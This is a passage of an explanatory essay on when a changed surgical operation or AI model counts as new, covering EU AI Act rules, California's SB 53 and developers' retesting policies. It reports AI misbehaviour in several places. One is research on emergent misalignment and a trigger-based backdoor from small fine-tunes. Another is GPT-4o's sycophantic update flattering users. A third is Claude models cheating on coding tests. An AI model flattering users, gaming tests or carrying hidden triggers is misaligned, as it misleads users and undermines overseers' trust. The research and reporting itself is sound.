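A surgeon could make a similar agreement with her hospital. She might list the changes she expects to make over the next 100 patients, such as moving the ports, leaving out the drain and joining the bowel lower down. She would explain how she will check the effect of each change, and agree what results would make her stop. The development stage of IDEAL already works rather like this. The committee sees the changes together, which is an advantage over ordinary review because ten changes that each look trivial may matter in combination. For example, someone may notice that leaving out the drain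 makes it harder to detect a leak from the lower join.

The plan requires more work at the start, some of it on changes the surgeon never makes. She also has to foresee what she will want to change, which is hard because many ideas come during an operation. Anything outside the plan would need a new decision. She could avoid that by writing the plan broadly ("adjustments to port placement and dissection as experience requires"), but then the committee would be approving drift in advance.

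A change to a surgical technique is harder to test in advance than a change to a program. A manufacturer can often run the changed program on stored scans and compare its answers with the old program's before any patient depends on it. A surgeon can practise a new step on a simulator or a cadaver, but she can learn its complication rate only by operating on patients.

A stopping rule is therefore essential. Suppose she agrees to stop if six or more of the 100 patients have the complication. If the true rate were still 2%, she would stop wrongly about one time in 65. If it had already drifted to 3.3%, she would stop only about one time in nine. A limit like this protects patients from a change that goes badly wrong, but it would miss most gradual increases.

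### Logs of modifications

A log keeps small changes from going uncounted. Some of the IDEAL studies reported their changes very well, and *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation* describes how. Their researchers collected data on each case as it took place, interviewed surgeons after each operation, or read the operation notes. They could then record what had changed, from which patient onwards, why, and with what benefits or drawbacks.

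Logs also help surgeons learn from one another. If a surgeon finds that a change causes bleeding and abandons it without reporting it, a colleague elsewhere may try the same change the next year. Abandoned changes are perhaps the most useful entries in a log, and surgeons have the least reason to publish them.

The main drawback is the time this takes. An interview after every operation is reasonable in a study of 40 patients, but a hospital that performs thousands of operations a year could not do it for all of them. It could limit the log to recently approved procedures, or add one line to the operation note for anything the surgeon did differently from the approved version. Busy surgeons might leave that line blank even when they had changed something, and anyone reading the note would be unable to tell whether a change had gone unreported.

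A log doesn't start a review by itself, so the hospital could add a rule that the committee looks again after a set number of changes, such as five. The committee would then review the operation in the illustration halfway through the series of changes, at a rate of about 2.6%, without anyone having to estimate a risk. The rule is crude, because it would count five changes of dressing the same as five changes in how the surgeon joins the bowel.

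A log of changes would also revive the argument about how finely to divide an operation. Moving three ports could count as one change or three. Software raises the same problem, and the FDA says that each altered line of code may not be a separate change to the device. Surgeons could group their changes to avoid the committee or split them to gain its protection. Still, even a miscounted log would give the committee a record to question, which it lacks when surgeons don't write their changes down.

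### Monitoring outcomes continuously

Monitoring patients' results can in principle detect drift that nobody has reported or even noticed, whereas the other remedies all need somebody to recognise a change. It works best when the harm is large. A study with roughly 110 patients in each group could distinguish the metal hip's 13% revision rate from an ordinary rate of about 3%. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that the hip's high revision rate "became evident after 9 months" in the Australian registry.

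Drift is harder to detect because enough small changes must accumulate before monitoring can pick them up. If a large registry had established the old complication rate at 2%, a hospital would not need a comparison group, but it would still need about 1,100 patients to detect a rate of 3.3% with the same 80% power. At 200 operations a year, that would take five and a half years, during which about 14 more patients would have the complication than at the old rate. Several hospitals could find the increase sooner by pooling their results, but only if their surgeons had drifted in the same direction.

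The hospital must also add up all the results since the last reviewed version, even though they come from slightly different operations. If it restarted the count whenever the surgeon changed something, it would in effect be comparing each change with the latest version, and each count would be too small to show anything.

The national average can also shift. If surgeons everywhere adopt the same harmful change, the average rises along with each hospital's rate, and no hospital stands out. Comparing current rates with the rate from before the change would show the increase, provided that somebody had measured the earlier rate.

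Monitoring that begins after a scandal may produce very little evidence. In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers of vaginal mesh to study the safety of products already in use. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of these orders. In 79 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the device, and in 26 it changed the indication so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 only seven studies were under way and none had reported results. Withdrawing the products may have protected future patients, but women who already had the mesh learned nothing about their own risks. Heneghan and colleagues want registries and follow-up studies to be required from approval.

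Registries often adjust a surgeon's results for how ill her patients were, so that she doesn't look worse for taking on difficult cases. This adjustment can hide a gradual change of indication. If she begins to offer an operation to frailer patients, more of them will have complications, but her adjusted complication rate may stay level because the adjustment allows for their frailty. The hospital would have to look at the unadjusted figures too, and at who the patients are, to notice that she is now operating on people whom the committee never considered.

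## When AI law treats a changed model as a new one

An AI developer can change its product far more often than a surgeon changes an operation, and every user may receive the new version on the same day. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate thresholds for changes to AI systems and to general-purpose models. A system is a finished product, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model is the trained network inside many such products, and it can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. The company that puts either on the market under its own name is its provider and carries most of the legal duties.

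### Changes to high-risk systems

The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those for recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

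The European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the Act's definition of a substantial modification. It is a change to a system already on the market or in use that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. A system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment.

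The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold than the definition. The European Commission's *Recital 128* requires a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, for example a new operating system or software architecture, while the definition requires that compliance actually be affected. NICE and the English hospitals differed similarly over whether a modified operation "may have" or is "likely" to have different results. A provider that doesn't know what its update will do could likewise conclude either that it needs a new assessment or that it doesn't.

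The exemption for planned changes matters most for systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider settled them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical devices. Both approaches have the same weakness, which is that a provider that describes many possible changes at the start will have fewer to reassess later. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment.

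The paper's example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. CERRE does not think the Act gives a clear answer in three other cases. The retailer might only retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy between demographic groups. It might only lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplies. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one.

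In a second example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update is exempt, but the alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it with, and it may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Like the hip implant that combined parts of earlier devices, the new combination has never been assessed as a whole, and it isn't clear which vendor should assess it.

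The definition points to the initial assessment, so the reference version is reasonably clear. In principle this should limit incremental drift, because a provider can't use last month's version as its baseline. But the definition refers to "a change" and has no equivalent of the FDA's instruction to consider the sum of the changes. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has become substantial, but warns that this would add to providers' work. The think tank's caution about new burdens is unsurprising, since its members include companies as well as regulators, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included the paper.

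Reassessing a changed model unnecessarily should take less work than it first appears, because the EU's general guide to product rules, on which the Act's concept draws, lets a manufacturer skip repeat tests of anything the modification did not affect.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. When the rules start, most high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt until someone significantly modifies them, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. Vendors will therefore have a reason not to update old systems, even where an update would make them safer.

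### A new purpose for an unchanged system

An old operation can become a new one when surgeons offer it to different patients, and the EU AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, even if it doesn't change the software. So does a company that makes a substantial modification to somebody else's high-risk system.

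Suppose a company pays for access to a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The chatbot's original provider must help by giving the company information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers could not turn its system into a high-risk one.

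A purpose that emerges gradually is much harder to classify. In another case CERRE discusses, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Staff in the personnel department still rank candidates themselves, but they start asking the assistant to summarise CVs, and then to compare candidates' skills and degrees. No one ever decides to use it for recruitment. An assistant that can plan and use other software might even start such a task by itself while pursuing a broader goal.

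The law's definition of intended purpose relies on what the provider wrote in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. That works for a product with one use, but it doesn't help much with a general-purpose assistant, which has no assessed purpose to compare an update against. Without one, there is no baseline for deciding whether the updated model has a "different indication", as a hospital might ask about a modified technique.

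### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify another company's model, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission uses a number to judge whether a change is significant.

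As an "indicative criterion" of a significant change, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. The guidelines give a common approximation for language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so it cancels out when we divide the fine-tuning compute by the original training compute. In practice, the rule therefore depends on whether the company trained the model on more than a third as much text as its original developer did. The Commission prefers a relative threshold because a fixed amount of compute would be easier to reach with a large model than with a small one, even if both received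 the same new data.

If the company can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The second figure can be much stricter than the ordinary threshold. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the ordinary threshold is 3 × 10^24, but a company that doesn't know the training compute would face one about 90 times lower. That company could therefore become a provider by doing the same fine-tuning that a better-informed company could do without becoming one.

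For an ordinary model, the new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification and the data used for it. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models, including evaluating them, reducing their risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

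The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not legally binding, but they indicate how the Commission will enforce the Act. Their download page lists no later version. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

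### A provider's own later versions

The one-third rule doesn't apply when a developer updates its own model. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. Whatever the same provider does to the model after that, before or after release, it legally remains the same model.

The scope of the threshold changed late in the drafting. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarises the April 2025 draft, under which a provider's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, confirms that the final threshold applies only to modifications by other companies.

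The European Commission has since explained that it counts every version from one pre-training run as one model for legal certainty. Developers often make small changes after release, and they also make large ones and market the result under a new name, but the Commission says nobody can currently draw a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant modifications. It acknowledges that a release advertised as new may not be new in law, and that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether it is.

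Birchley and colleagues proposed giving up the word "innovation" because nobody could define it, but the Commission has kept the word "model" and defined it so broadly that the problem rarely comes up. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) found that the guidelines only partly settled whether later changes to a model would end this grace period. Under its broad definition, the Commission now accepts that the period may still cover a version released today if it descends from an old enough pre-training run.

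The most advanced models remain subject to risk assessment even when every version counts as the same model. Their providers must assess systemic risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions. This duty applies whether or not an update creates a new model, so a provider can't avoid it by arguing that the update is too small. Providers of less advanced models must keep their documentation up to date, but need not test each version for systemic risk.

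### Twelve fine-tunes

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations, and another company fine-tunes it twelve times, using 3 × 10^23 operations each time. Each fine-tune uses 3% of the original compute. The threshold is a third, so none of them makes the company a provider. Together they use 36%, so if the company had to add them up, the twelfth would cross the threshold.

The guidelines contain no instruction to add up successive modifications by another company, though the Commission could still treat a planned series as one modification, since it promises to consider each case on its facts. The Commission also refers to the "original model" without explaining which version that is when a company modifies a model that has already been modified. If it means the latest version, the threshold rises with each modification. After eleven fine-tunes, the model's total training compute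 is 1.33 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, or 4.4 × 10^24.

The result also depends on who does the work and what they know.

| Who fine-tunes the model | Threshold (operations) | Each fine-tune | All twelve together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company that knows the original compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Above, but no rule requires adding them |
| Another company that cannot know or estimate it | 3.3 × 10^22 | Above | Above |
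| The original provider | None | Same model | Same model |
| Either of them, under the April 2025 draft | About 3 × 10^21 | Above | Above |

The second row assumes that the original isn't classed as a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training used *more* than 10^25 operations, so the original falls just outside the presumption. If the original provider does the fine-tuning, however, the compute from each fine-tune counts towards the model's total, because the European Commission expects providers to track that total throughout a model's life. The first fine-tune would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^25, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks.

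Another company could do the same fine-tune without notifying anyone. The April draft would have prevented this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the draft would have required a company modifying a model below the 10^25 threshold to add the original model's compute to its own. If the total exceeded the threshold, the company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The final text's section on such companies omits that test.

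Twelve companies might also fine-tune the model once each, with each starting from the previous company's version. No single company would come near the threshold, but the last would be selling a model whose added training since its developer released it came to more than a third of the original training. The companies might not know about each other, much like the three surgeons whose nine changes nobody had recorded in one place.

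### A small fine-tune on insecure code

The one-third rule assumes that a significant change takes a lot of training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a change in behaviour that took very little training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code containing a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples didn't discuss ethics, politics or AI.

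The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some of these recommended dangerous acts, and others said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. On a wider set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which is probably a better guide to how common the behaviour was. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, showed the same effect, giving misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5% of the time.

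The controls are stronger evidence against a compute threshold than the headline rate is. One group of models was trained on 6,000 examples of secure code and did not become misaligned. Another was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Those models almost never gave misaligned answers. All three kinds of training used roughly the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold, however low, could separate the harmful fine-tune from the harmless ones.

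The amounts involved were also tiny. If the 10^25-operation model in the example had trained on 10 trillion tokens, the Commission's formula would give it about 167 billion parameters. At 500 tokens for each of the 6,000 examples, a similar fine-tune of that model would need 3 million tokens and about 3 × 10^18 operations. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in one of the twelve fine-tunes, and about a millionth of the one-third threshold. The 500-token figure is a guess, but an error of a factor of ten would hardly change the comparison.

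Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its answers, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the misalignment. So a very small change can make a model worse or better.

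These models are less certain to count as significantly changed under EU law. The Commission asks about generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and the insecure-code training didn't make GPT-4o more capable. A company could argue that a chatbot that sometimes gives appalling answers is a bad product but not a systemic risk. But the Commission justifies its one-third threshold partly on the grounds that, above it, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how the modification will change the systemic risk. Betley and colleagues didn't foresee how their modification would change the model's behaviour, even though it was at about a millionth of that threshold.

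Under the European Commission's guidelines, a small fine-tune with large effects could still qualify, because the legal test is whether there is a significant change, and compute is only an indicator of one. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "specifically when" a modification uses more than a third of the original compute, and most companies will presumably follow this simpler rule.

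Betley and colleagues, however, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, so OpenAI kept control of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The European Commission mentions control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. OpenAI might therefore count as having made the change, in which case the result would be the same model as before.

### Why the Commission counts compute anyway

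A developer has to reserve computers before a large training run, so it can estimate the compute in advance. It can check the estimate afterwards from the number of processors, how long they ran and how heavily it used them. Neither step requires anyone to predict whether the change will do harm, which was the weak point of almost every test in surgery. A developer's optimism about its fine-tune doesn't change how much compute it used.

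Hospitals get the same advantage from asking whether a surgeon has done an operation before. The European Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but it wanted conditions that many small companies could check easily. That is a reasonable aim, because a threshold low enough to include 3 million tokens of fine-tuning would cover nearly every company that adapts a model for its customers. If the original was among the most advanced models, each of those companies would take on duties designed for the original model's developer.

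The figure is somewhat easier to dispute than this suggests, though. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and the total in the twelve-fine-tune example exceeds the threshold by only 8%. An honest company could estimate 3 × 10^24 and conclude it was below the threshold. What counts as training compute also varies. For a model with systemic risk, a company must include the operations used to generate private training data, even for samples it discarded, but not those used to train a separate model that scores the answers.

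Some changes that could alter what a model does in the world involve no training. A company can give the model access to email and payment systems, rewrite its standing instructions or remove a filter that blocks dangerous requests. CERRE includes such changes among those regulators should consider for high-risk systems, where the legal test concerns compliance and purpose. The rule for general-purpose models doesn't count them because it measures training compute.

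An alternative is to test the model's behaviour after every change, but this can miss serious problems. Testing would have exposed the insecure-code models if it had included questions about ruling the world. In the same study, Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem, because the model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker but less than 0.1% of the time without it.

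Compute is a fair measure of how much new material has gone into a model, which is what matters for two of the duties the rule assigns, documenting training data and respecting copyright. But it is a poor way to tell whether tests of the earlier version still apply.

### California's "substantially modified version"

California's law on advanced models, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

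The law requires large developers to explain, in the safety framework they must publish, how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". It doesn't define "substantially modified" itself, so each developer sets its own threshold for novelty. This is roughly like an English hospital policy that uses the term "major modification", except that the surgeon would write the policy and have to publish her definition. Publication is an improvement because outsiders can at least compare a release with the developer's own criteria. But a developer that wants to file fewer reports can choose lenient criteria, and the law doesn't specify which earlier version a model should be compared with.

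California uses compute differently. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^24. The fine-tune takes the total to just over 10^26, and the law now covers the model, although neither stage alone would have reached the threshold. California therefore deals with drift explicitly when determining whether a model is a frontier model. Once a model passes the threshold, however, the law sets no number for deciding whether the next version is substantially modified.

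The law also does little about changes by other companies. It applies to developers that have used, or plan to use, enough compute to train a frontier model, so it normally wouldn't cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's. Betley and colleagues could have turned a frontier model into a misaligned one and sold it without having to publish a transparency report. The original developer might have had to publish one for the same change, depending on its own published criteria.

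At least one release has led to a public dispute under the law. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required certain safeguards against misbehavior by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation and said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act independently over long periods. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept its published promises. Nobody needed to decide whether the model was a substantially modified version of an earlier one, because OpenAI had issued a safety report for it.

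### The US federal framework

A June 2026 presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

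The framework's text is not public, so outsiders can't tell which updates count as new models under it. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If every update counted and the government took the full 30 days each time, a developer that updates its models every month would nearly always have a version waiting. If only models with a new name counted, the developer could avoid the wait by keeping the old name.

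## When AI developers retest an updated model

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT but kept its name, GPT-4o. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of the mistake. In the short first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI is unusually frank about how it decides whether an updated model is ready.

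### An update that passed its tests

By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the later stage of training in which a model imitates good answers and then learns from scores on its own answers. The scores combine several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

OpenAI's April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also tested the combined changes before release.

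| Check | What OpenAI looked for | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by expert staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
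| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers with doubts were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over these testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

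The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this fault, because it measured how much people liked the answers, and a model that flatters people should do well on that measure. The clear tissue edges in Norway had been misleading in the same way.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to a copy of the first account on Longterm Wiki, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

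### What OpenAI promised afterwards

OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. One lesson it drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations, add sycophancy tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Staff would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and could block a release over deception, unreliability or personality even if the user trial had gone well.

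The company has kept at least part of this promise. Its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 included results from sycophancy tests. It is harder to tell from outside whether a few uneasy testers could now stop a launch, because companies seldom announce the releases they decided against.

OpenAI already tested every update of this kind, and the April update went through the full process. The tests did not cover what went wrong, so a lower novelty threshold would have made no difference, even though the remark about small launches could suggest that the threshold had been too high.

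### Anthropic's former rule

Some tests are too slow to run on every update. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a developer may have to recruit people and measure how much better they do with the model's help. Developers' safety policies set out when to run such tests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a numerical rule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. Either of two changes was enough:

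- The model's results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved as much as they would with four times the effective compute.
- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with how efficiently the developer used it. Anthropic asks how many times more compute the older model would have needed to match the new one's results. If a developer doubles the number of operations and also finds training methods that get twice as much from each operation, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic described the concept as fairly new and its measurement as an open research question.

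Anthropic included the time limit because effective compute doesn't capture every way a model can improve. The company planned to track effective compute during pre-training, but a model can also improve through later fine-tuning, better prompts or software that lets it work through a task in steps. Anthropic had no good way to measure those improvements, so it counted months, which is crude but easy to check.

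Anthropic compared new models with the last model to have had a full assessment, much as the FDA compares a changed device with the last version it cleared. If three successive models each had 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would come near the threshold, but the third model would have 4.1 times the effective compute of the assessed version and would need a full assessment. Anthropic made all these judgements itself. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment of a model that met neither condition.

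### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after a full assessment, and an updated version, Opus 4.1, that August. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), the safety report for the update, states that Opus 4.1 did not need a new assessment because it met neither the time condition nor the effective compute condition. Outsiders could check the time condition from the release dates, which were less than three months apart. They could not check the effective compute condition, because the addendum includes no estimate of the increase.

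Anthropic still tested the model, although its policy did not require it to, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*. The company ran only automated tests for the catastrophic risks in its policy. It left out trials with human participants, sessions in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and new pre-release tests by government partners. In a separate check, an automated auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each version, mostly in extreme scenarios such as a request for help acquiring nuclear weapons.

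| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to requests that break the rules | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that tempt the model to cheat | 9% | 12% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 51% | 52% |
| The same impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 19% | 18% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |

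Cheating means meeting the literal requirements of a task but not its purpose, for example by writing code that prints the expected answer without working it out. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to do this in real use, but in the simulated conversations it cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often. These differences are small and go in both directions, which fits the company's description of the update as incremental.

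The retest also revealed a mistake in the earlier assessment. Anthropic had originally reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of the impossible tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. Compared with the wrong figure, Opus 4.1's 18% would have looked like a more than threefold increase. Developers that rely on old results without rerunning any will carry such errors forward, which is a good reason to retest the reference version alongside the update.

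Anthropic's rule partly avoided the guesswork in NICE's test, because a developer can use a low-effort automated test to decide whether a new model needs a more demanding one. This only works for traits the automated test measures. Anthropic did not directly score sycophancy in the simulated conversations, even though OpenAI's rollback had happened only a few months earlier. Anthropic's staff judged from a selection of the transcripts that sycophancy was present to a similar degree in both versions.

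### The rule since February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July and current as of 2 December, no longer includes the fourfold figure or the six-month count (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

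Anthropic has also changed which model it uses for comparison. It used to compare a new model with the last one it had fully assessed, and now compares it with the most capable one it has analysed. Once it has analysed a very strong model, it can release any number of weaker ones without triggering the rule. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi found it unsurprising that the release of Opus 4.8 in 2026 set off none of the policy's triggers, because the stronger Claude Mythos already existed.

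This comparison is reasonable for dangerous knowledge. If people can already use a stronger model under the same protections, a weaker one probably adds little risk. But models can be hard to rank. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still considered Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field, citing other evidence.

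Capability is also a poor guide to behaviour. Opus 5 was substantially more capable than Opus 4.8 and more accurate overall, yet it made up facts slightly more often. Even a model weaker than its predecessors can have a new behaviour problem. Anthropic tests for such problems and reports the results in the system card it publishes with every release, although, according to the card, it may skip costly trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

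### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) deals with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and any incremental update with an unexpectedly large increase in capabilities. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

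A developer can discover an unexpected increase in capability only by testing the update. OpenAI therefore wants "scalable" evaluations, which it can keep running as releases become more frequent, and periodic "deeper dives" to check that those evaluations still work. This seems sensible, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, notes that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests. Readers therefore can't judge how large a change must be for the scalable tests to detect it.

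OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting its duties under California's law and the EU's code of practice. Before deploying a model, the company records why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. Suppose OpenAI recorded that a model was safe partly because the model could not browse the internet. Giving the model a browser would then be a reason to reassess the risks, without any need to argue over whether the change was "significant". Surgeons rarely write down what a committee's approval depends on, though they easily could.

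In both cases the developer decides. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Google DeepMind also used numbers in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. It aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A fivefold increase would have called for a full assessment at Anthropic but not at Google DeepMind. After Anthropic extended its interval to six months that October, four months of fine-tuning progress would have called for an evaluation at Google DeepMind but not at Anthropic.

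These figures look more exact than the science behind them. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2024, it acknowledged that nobody could confidently predict how large a safety margin to leave between a model and a dangerous level of capability. Even so, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, found provisions on evaluation frequency in nine developers' policies.

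### New instructions for the same model

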